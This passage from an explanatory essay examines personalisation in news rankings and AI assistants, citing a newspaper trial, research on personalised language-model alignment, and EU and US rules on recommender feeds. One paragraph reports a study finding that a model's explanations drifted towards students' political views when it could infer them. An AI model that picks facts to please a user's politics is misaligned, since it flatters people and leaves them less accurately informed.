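score = 0.4 × popularity + 0.2 × recency + 0.2 × click performance + 0.2 × personal relevance

Each quantity runs from 0 to 100, so personal relevance can add at most 20 points. The other three keep their original proportions but now make up 80% of the score. An article that leads another by more than 25 points in the original ranking therefore stays ahead for every reader, because 80% of that lead is more than the 20 points personal relevance can add.

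With the personal element, readers clicked on 60.1% of the articles they saw, up from 52.4%. Clicks per reader rose by only 1.2%, while the number of articles each reader saw fell by 11.7%, so the click rate rose mostly because readers scrolled past fewer articles. They probably found what they wanted sooner, since they didn't click less, but the trial didn't measure whether they were better informed or more satisfied.

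The ranking also spread attention more widely. On an average day, the personalised group saw 245 different articles between them, and the other group saw 142. Views and clicks were spread slightly more evenly across the newspaper's sections. But these figures describe readers as a group, so, as with Netflix, they don't show whether each person's reading became more varied.

The trial also couldn't show how much the editors' limits helped, because both groups had them. It tested adding some personalisation to an edited page, and the results give good reason to do that. To find out what the editors contribute, Aftenposten would have to compare its page with a personalised one that the editors didn't control.

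### How far an assistant should adapt

Companies could also limit which parts of an assistant's behaviour adapt to the user. In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models* (2024), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues propose three levels of control. Laws set limits that nobody can switch off, companies add their own rules, and users adapt the model within both. Kirk and colleagues accept that one model trained on average preferences can't represent everyone, but worry that unlimited personalisation could invade privacy, encourage dependence and deepen political divisions.

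Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, emphasises how averaging people's preferences harms those in the minority. If 60% of the people who rate a model's answers like directness and 40% like careful caveats, training favours directness and the minority gets a worse assistant. Someone who is also in the minority on formality and detail is poorly served in all three respects. High average satisfaction can hide this, and satisfied users don't know what a better-adapted model would be like. Gârbacea also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in voting theory that no way of combining people's rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She acknowledges that the theorem doesn't formally apply to this kind of training, but uses it to argue that any way of averaging involves a choice of values.

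The argument is sound but limited, and the evidence that personalisation solves the problem is weaker. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% on a benchmark called LaMP, which tests how well models predict or imitate a person's own output, not whether the person is better off. In PRISM-X, people on average rated the model trained on individual preferences only slightly higher than the one trained on pooled preferences. That average could still hide a large gain for people with unusual preferences, who concern Gârbacea most.

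The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, because Gârbacea also wants limits. She would let models freely adapt their style, tone and level of detail, but she would require safeguards on sensitive or value-laden subjects and keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone.

This division is sensible but hard to apply to emphasis, which Gârbacea groups with style and tone. A model can explain a tax policy accurately to a left-wing and a right-wing reader and still give each reader the facts that suit their politics. Jain and colleagues found that explanations moved towards students' political views when the model could infer those views accurately. On contested questions, the choice of facts should therefore be subject to the same limits as accuracy.

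### What European law requires

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users some control over recommender systems. Online platforms must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommenders use and any options for changing them. If there are several options, platforms must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the site or app where the ranking appears.

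Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't use profiling. Profiling is automated analysis of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests.

The article doesn't require platforms to offer a chronological feed or to make the feed without profiling the default. A platform could comply by ranking posts by their total number of replies. That would remove the personal predictions but could still fill the feed with quarrels.

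#### A Dutch lawsuit and an Irish investigation

So far, much of the enforcement of this right has come from a civil lawsuit. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta hid its non-profiled feed behind a logo, and that users who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach for each type of content and to stop its apps from switching back to the profiled feed, according to DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025).

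Meta changed its apps for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). In March, an appeal court upheld the order and raised the cap on penalty payments from €5 million to €10 million, as MLex reported in *Meta faces higher penalty cap in Dutch ruling over non-profiled feeds* (2026). Meta said it would challenge the decision, according to Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026).

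The court's order applies only in the Netherlands, and Meta left its apps unchanged in the rest of the EU, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had complained to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, in April 2025, together with Bits of Freedom and others. The regulator supervises Meta because the company's European base is in Ireland. Thirteen months after the complaint, it opened formal investigations into Facebook and Instagram (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). They examine whether users can easily choose a feed without profiling and whether the design manipulates them away from it. The regulator can fine Meta up to 6% of its turnover.

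#### The Commission's cases

The European Commission has concentrated on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require very large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to mental health. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to adequately assess and reduce the risks of features such as infinite scroll and its highly personalised recommender, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. TikTok called the finding "entirely meritless". In July, the Commission raised similar objections to Facebook and Instagram, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

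On 6 November, the European Commission announced a second preliminary finding against TikTok's recommender in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. According to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), this was the fifth preliminary finding in the TikTok case, and the company had not yet faced far-reaching consequences.

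The Good Lobby, a campaign group, objects that the Commission enforces these articles but not the right to a feed without profiling. The Commission's approach has some merit, because changing a harmful design helps people who never open the settings. But this approach requires evidence about risks and remedies, whereas anyone with a phone can check whether an app remembers which feed they chose.

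### American rules for minors

Two laws passed in 2024, New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, bar platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's consent. Both define such feeds broadly as ones that select or rank posts using information associated with the user or their device. Minors can still see posts from accounts they have chosen to follow.

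Until the end of 2026, the Californian law as passed applies only to users the platform knows are minors. From January 2027, platforms must reasonably establish that someone is an adult before giving them such a feed without parental consent. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block the feed rule while the industry group NetChoice challenged the law. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published proposed rules in September 2025.

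These laws require less of users than the European right does, because a teenager doesn't have to find a setting. But they also apply to harmless personalisation, such as suggesting chess videos to a girl who likes chess. A feed that showed every teenager the same popular but upsetting videos would not count as addictive under either definition.

### What a setting leaves unchanged

Controls mainly help the people who use them. The news study's page had 22 sliders for politics alone, and the researchers suspect that the extra mental effort is one reason people enjoyed it less. Someone with a dozen apps is unlikely to maintain a dozen such pages. A simple choice that the app remembers takes much less effort, so the Dutch ruling matters more than its narrow subject suggests. But most people probably keep the default feed.

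Other users will find the controls and ask for less variety. Feeds in the news study became less diverse with or without sliders, and ranking tweets by readers' stated preferences removed many of their opponents' posts. It isn't obvious that anyone should stop a reader who knowingly chooses this. Gârbacea suggests the gentler approach of also learning people's meta-preferences, since many would prefer not to be in a filter bubble. A news app could ask a reader once how much disagreement she wants to see, then keep to her answer even when she is too tired to want any.

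Turning personalisation off can also have drawbacks. Article 38 applies to very large online shops as well as social media, and Wayfair's customers returned fewer products when its rankings were personalised. A shopper who opts out may gain privacy but end up with less suitable products.

Some effects of personalisation remain after a user opts out. People who switched off X's algorithm still followed the accounts it had led them to. In Kaye's simulations, personalised rankings lead hotels to raise their prices for everybody. If this happens, a traveller who switches to the ordinary ranking loses the better match and still pays the higher price.
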